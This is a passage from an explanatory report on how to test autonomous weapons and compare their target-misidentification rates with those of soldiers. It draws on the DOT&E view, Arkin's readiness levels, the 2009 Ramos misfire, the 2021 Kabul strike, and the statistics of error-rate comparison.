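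More field trials alone would not close the gap between the certainty the law asks for and what testing can show. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has concluded that dedicated operational tests cannot adequately cover the complexity that software and AI models add. It calls for more simulation, provided that testers validate the simulators with live data.

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a newer paper by the ethical governor's inventor, Arkin, with Wagner and colleagues, proposes grading each weapon by "autonomous readiness levels". The US defence research agency DARPA funded the work. Level 0 means the proposed use is illegal. Level 1 means minimal legal compliance as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers express percentage improvements on that baseline. Testers would run many simulated variants of a mission and combine the weapon's simulated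 behaviour with ratings of its design and of the mission's difficulty.

The numerical grade does not settle the legal question by itself, because a lawyer judges which level counts as lawful. The example mission reuses the 2009 convoy scenario, which again begins after the drone has correctly identified its target. The simulator would also record what the weapon's sensors report, so testers could include misidentified targets. The paper describes the method but contains no test results.

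### What is known about soldiers' mistakes

The National Academies committee expects users to judge an AI system against whatever they used before. For a weapon that identifies targets, the comparison is usually with soldiers, and there is little systematic information about how often soldiers misidentify targets.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009, in which Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts showed that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised fire on what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The agreement between the reports was falsely reassuring, perhaps because the snipers and the gunners had seen the same movement.

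Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He opposes letting such software decide, because soldiers in close combat have to infer intent. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks autonomous weapons are more workable at high altitude or on the open ocean, where fewer things could cause errors.

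In August 2021, American analysts followed a white car in Kabul for about eight hours, mistook its driver's water containers for explosives, and ordered a drone strike that killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the laws of war. The case fits Chapa's distinction, since the inspector general accepted a belief that was sincere but false. It also shows that people, like classifiers, can repeat the same mistake through hours of video.

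Total civilian casualties are harder to find than individual cases, and the records are getting worse. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the US military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since those cuts, and that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration of the civilian-protection programme. In its own report on 2025, the military admits to its biggest incidents of civilian harm in years but leaves dozens of victims unaccounted for, according to *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026).

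Even complete casualty figures would not give the rate of misidentification. They would include civilians whom commanders expected to die beside a lawful target and people who died because a weapon missed, but omit mistaken attacks in which nobody was hurt. They also would not separate errors caused by misread images from errors caused by outdated records, which were the likely cause of the strike on the school in Minab.

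### Why "better than a soldier" is hard to measure

The denominator of soldiers' error rate is the number of people they assessed, including everyone they decided not to shoot, and nobody records that number. If a unit wrongly attacks five groups in a year, its error rate is 5% if it assessed 100 groups and 0.1% if it assessed 5,000. The Pentagon's comparison of Maven with human analysts does have a denominator, but the analysts were identifying objects in images and were not under fire.

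A fair comparison also needs drones and soldiers to face the same mix of cases. Suppose a drone errs in 1% of its cases and soldiers err in 5% of theirs. The drone's error rate is five times lower. But if commanders send the drone to open trench lines and the soldiers to villages, the soldiers might have erred in only 0.5% of the drone's cases, half the drone's rate.

Software can make fewer attacks on civilians than soldiers do simply by firing less often. To show that software is better, a study should therefore compare the two when they correctly identify the same share of combatants, or report both that share and the rate of attacks on civilians.

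Confirming a small difference in error rates takes many cases. If soldiers misidentify 2% of the civilians they assess and a weapon misidentifies 1%, a test needs about 2,300 civilians assessed by soldiers and another 2,300 by the weapon to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, it needs more than 23,000 for each. In a comparison made during actual combat, these errors would be civilian deaths.

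A soldier and a weapon with the same error rate would not be equally dangerous. Devitt expects people to demand many times more competence from a weapon, because the same fault can recur in hundreds or thousands of copies. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of mistaking a farmer's tool for a rifle, and they err independently, about ten will make the mistake. If 1,000 drones run the same network, and there is a 1% chance that it mistakes a new type of tool for a rifle, the average is also ten, but probably either none of the drones will make the mistake or all 1,000 will. Soldiers' errors also spread through shared training and false reports, so the contrast is less sharp in practice.

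*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* concludes that nobody can compare machine and human reliability directly, because people always maintain a weapon and choose where to send it. It proposes comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use conventional ones. This comparison is better for a commander deciding whether to adopt a veto, and it would include any effect the veto has on how carefully operators work.

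An armed force could run a more controlled test by having investigators establish who the people in recorded scenes were, then showing the scenes to soldiers and software with the same time to decide. Error rates for both could then be calculated over the same scenes. The test would leave out the fear and exhaustion that Arkin thinks worsen soldiers' decisions, and the local knowledge that can improve them. Comparing units with and without the weapon in real operations would include these factors, but it would require much better records of civilian harm than the US military now keeps.
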